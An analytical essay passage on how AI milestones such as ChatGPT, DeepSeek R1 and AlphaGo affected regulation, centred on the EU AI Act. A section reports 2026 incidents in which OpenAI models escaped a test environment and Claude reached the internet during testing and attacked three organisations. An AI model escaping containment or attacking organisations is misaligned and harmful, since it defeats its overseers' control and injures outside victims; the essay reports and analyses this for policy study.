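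ChatGPT's influence is most plausible in Parliament's separate rules. In April 2023 a dozen members working on the law warned in an open letter that AI was advancing faster than policymakers had expected. By then GPT-4 and the call for a pause in AI development had also made news, so ChatGPT was one of several possible causes. The argument continued in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy proposed that companies follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules for these models. The final agreement was a compromise.

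Most of this response is still in force. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. Developers of such models must test them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

### DeepSeek and American policy

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled some of the best American ones and seemed to have cost far less to build. A week later Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost 17% of its market value in one day. Engelsberg Ideas' *China's AI Sputnik moment is not what it seems* reports that American technology stocks lost $1 trillion in total and that the investor Marc Andreessen called R1 a Sputnik moment. President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry.

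Several US policies that look like responses to DeepSeek's R1 model were under way before the stock market reacted to it. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and the outgoing Biden administration had announced wider limits a week before R1 came out. On 23 January 2025, four days before the stock market fell, Trump ordered officials to write an AI action plan. The July plan called for the United States to win a race in AI, but Trump might well have wanted that without DeepSeek.

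The measures that can be tied to DeepSeek most directly were small. Texas, New York and Virginia, for example, banned its app from government devices within weeks. Chip export policy moved in both directions. In April 2025 the federal government stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence, then said in July that it would grant licences. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200.

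The response may have been weak partly because people drew opposite lessons from R1. Some thought China was catching up and should face tighter restrictions, while others thought the restrictions had pushed Chinese engineers to do more with less. DeLeo and colleagues list framing among the factors that determine an event's influence, and people have much less room to disagree about what went wrong after an oil spill.

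An article in the policy journal American Affairs argues that DeepSeek's technical advances were overstated, but that the reaction showed how complacent many Americans had been about China despite the available evidence. If so, some of the alarm was a justified correction by people who hadn't been paying attention. Investors' alarm didn't last, and by July 2025 Nvidia was worth more than $4 trillion, well above its value before the January fall. That doesn't prove that investors had overreacted, since they had learned a lot about demand for chips in the meantime.

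### The 2026 escapes and the European Commission

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, in which its models escaped a test environment. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. These incidents had victims, unlike a game of Go, so they are closer to Birkland's definition of a focusing event.

The Commission's AI Office asked both companies for information in October. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the requests. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog summary of the Euronews report, the office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests covered security, external evaluation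 and how companies monitor the use of their models. She added that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. As of 6 December, a Commission spokesperson would say only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

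These powers come from the AI Act rather than the incidents. Two years before anyone knew what the first big case would be, the Act set 2 August 2026 as the date when the Commission could start enforcing the rules for general-purpose models. Without the escapes, the AI Office would probably have begun with another case, perhaps over paperwork or copyright. The office may not be able to act on the escapes themselves, because the law exempts research. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers dispute whether this exemption applies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks.

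### Milestones that changed little

All of these cases are famous partly because governments reacted, so looking only at them would exaggerate how often milestones change policy. AlphaGo had less effect in the United States. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations argued that China had correctly understood how important recent AI progress was, while the United States still needed a surge of attention and funding like the one after Sputnik. The White House did publish AI reports in late 2016, but reports cost much less than a national programme. Go is also a bigger part of Chinese and Korean culture than of American culture, so AlphaGo's win was a much bigger event in China and Korea.

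GPT-3, which OpenAI released in June 2020, was a large advance in the same technology as ChatGPT, and the European Commission was drafting the AI Act at the time. Yet the proposal it published ten months later had no specific rules for general-purpose models. People had to apply for access to GPT-3, while anyone could try ChatGPT for free, which supports the idea that policymakers respond to what the public can see. But visibility can't be the full explanation, because GPT-3 was also less capable and may have arrived too late in the drafting to affect the proposal.

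Chance also makes milestones look influential. SPRI, a Korean software policy institute, lists eight AI plans, reports and new government bodies or institutes from the United States, China, Japan and South Korea between April and December 2016. Suppose a country publishes an average of one major AI plan a year, at random times:

chance of at least one plan within a year of any date = 1 − e⁻¹ = 63%

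With four such countries, the chance that at least one publishes a plan within the year is 1 − e⁻⁴, or 98%. Someone who picks any date and looks for a government that "responded" will almost always find one.

A fairer test would start with a list of milestones that experts had ranked by technical importance, without considering what governments did next. Researchers could then check whether new policies were more common in the months after a milestone than in other months. They would also have to read earlier drafts and budgets, as in the Korean and European cases, because a plan published after a milestone may contain little new.

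### Whether strong rules need a disaster

Some people who want strict regulation of AI expect that only a shocking incident will bring it. The *Exxon Valdez* case supports them, since the spill led to strict regulation after years of argument had not. A theory by Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, described in Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), explains why. They argued that a stable group often controls how people define an issue and who gets a say in it, so policy can stay the same for decades until that control breaks down.

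The EU's AI Act is a strong counterexample to the claim that governments regulate AI only after a memorable event. The Commission proposed it in 2021 without an AI disaster, and member states were drafting duties for general-purpose models before most people had heard of a chatbot that could write essays. AI milestones also don't reliably lead to safety rules. After AlphaGo, South Korea and China set out to build AI faster, and Trump responded to DeepSeek by saying that American companies needed to compete harder. An impressive result can make officials more afraid of losing a race than of the technology. An incident with victims seems more likely to produce safety rules, but governments have had little experience of such incidents so far.

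Critics of regulation by shock worry that the rules will fit the last event and that interest will then fade. DeLeo and colleagues give them some support. The window for change lasts only while the public and the media focus on a disaster and the recovery from it, and officials in a hurry may adopt whatever policy is ready. ChatGPT can't have been the reason for the AI Act's research exemption, because member states had included one in the position they adopted six days after the chatbot's launch. The exemption is therefore not evidence that the law was fitted to the last event, even though the law may not cover a model that escapes during a company's own tests.

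Fading attention is a bigger problem for measures that depend on it than for laws. Investigations and speeches can stop, but the AI Act's duties remain until legislators repeal or change them. Birkland likewise thought that some events lead to lasting change. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), he found that an event's effect depends partly on the groups already active on an issue, which often try to expand or contain the issue afterward.

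Advocates who expect a shock therefore have good reason to write detailed proposals before it comes. The Commission could question OpenAI and Anthropic within three months of their disclosures because the rules, the office and the fines already existed. If the Commission concludes that the research exemption covers escapes during testing, legislators will have to amend the law, possibly after most people have forgotten about Hugging Face.
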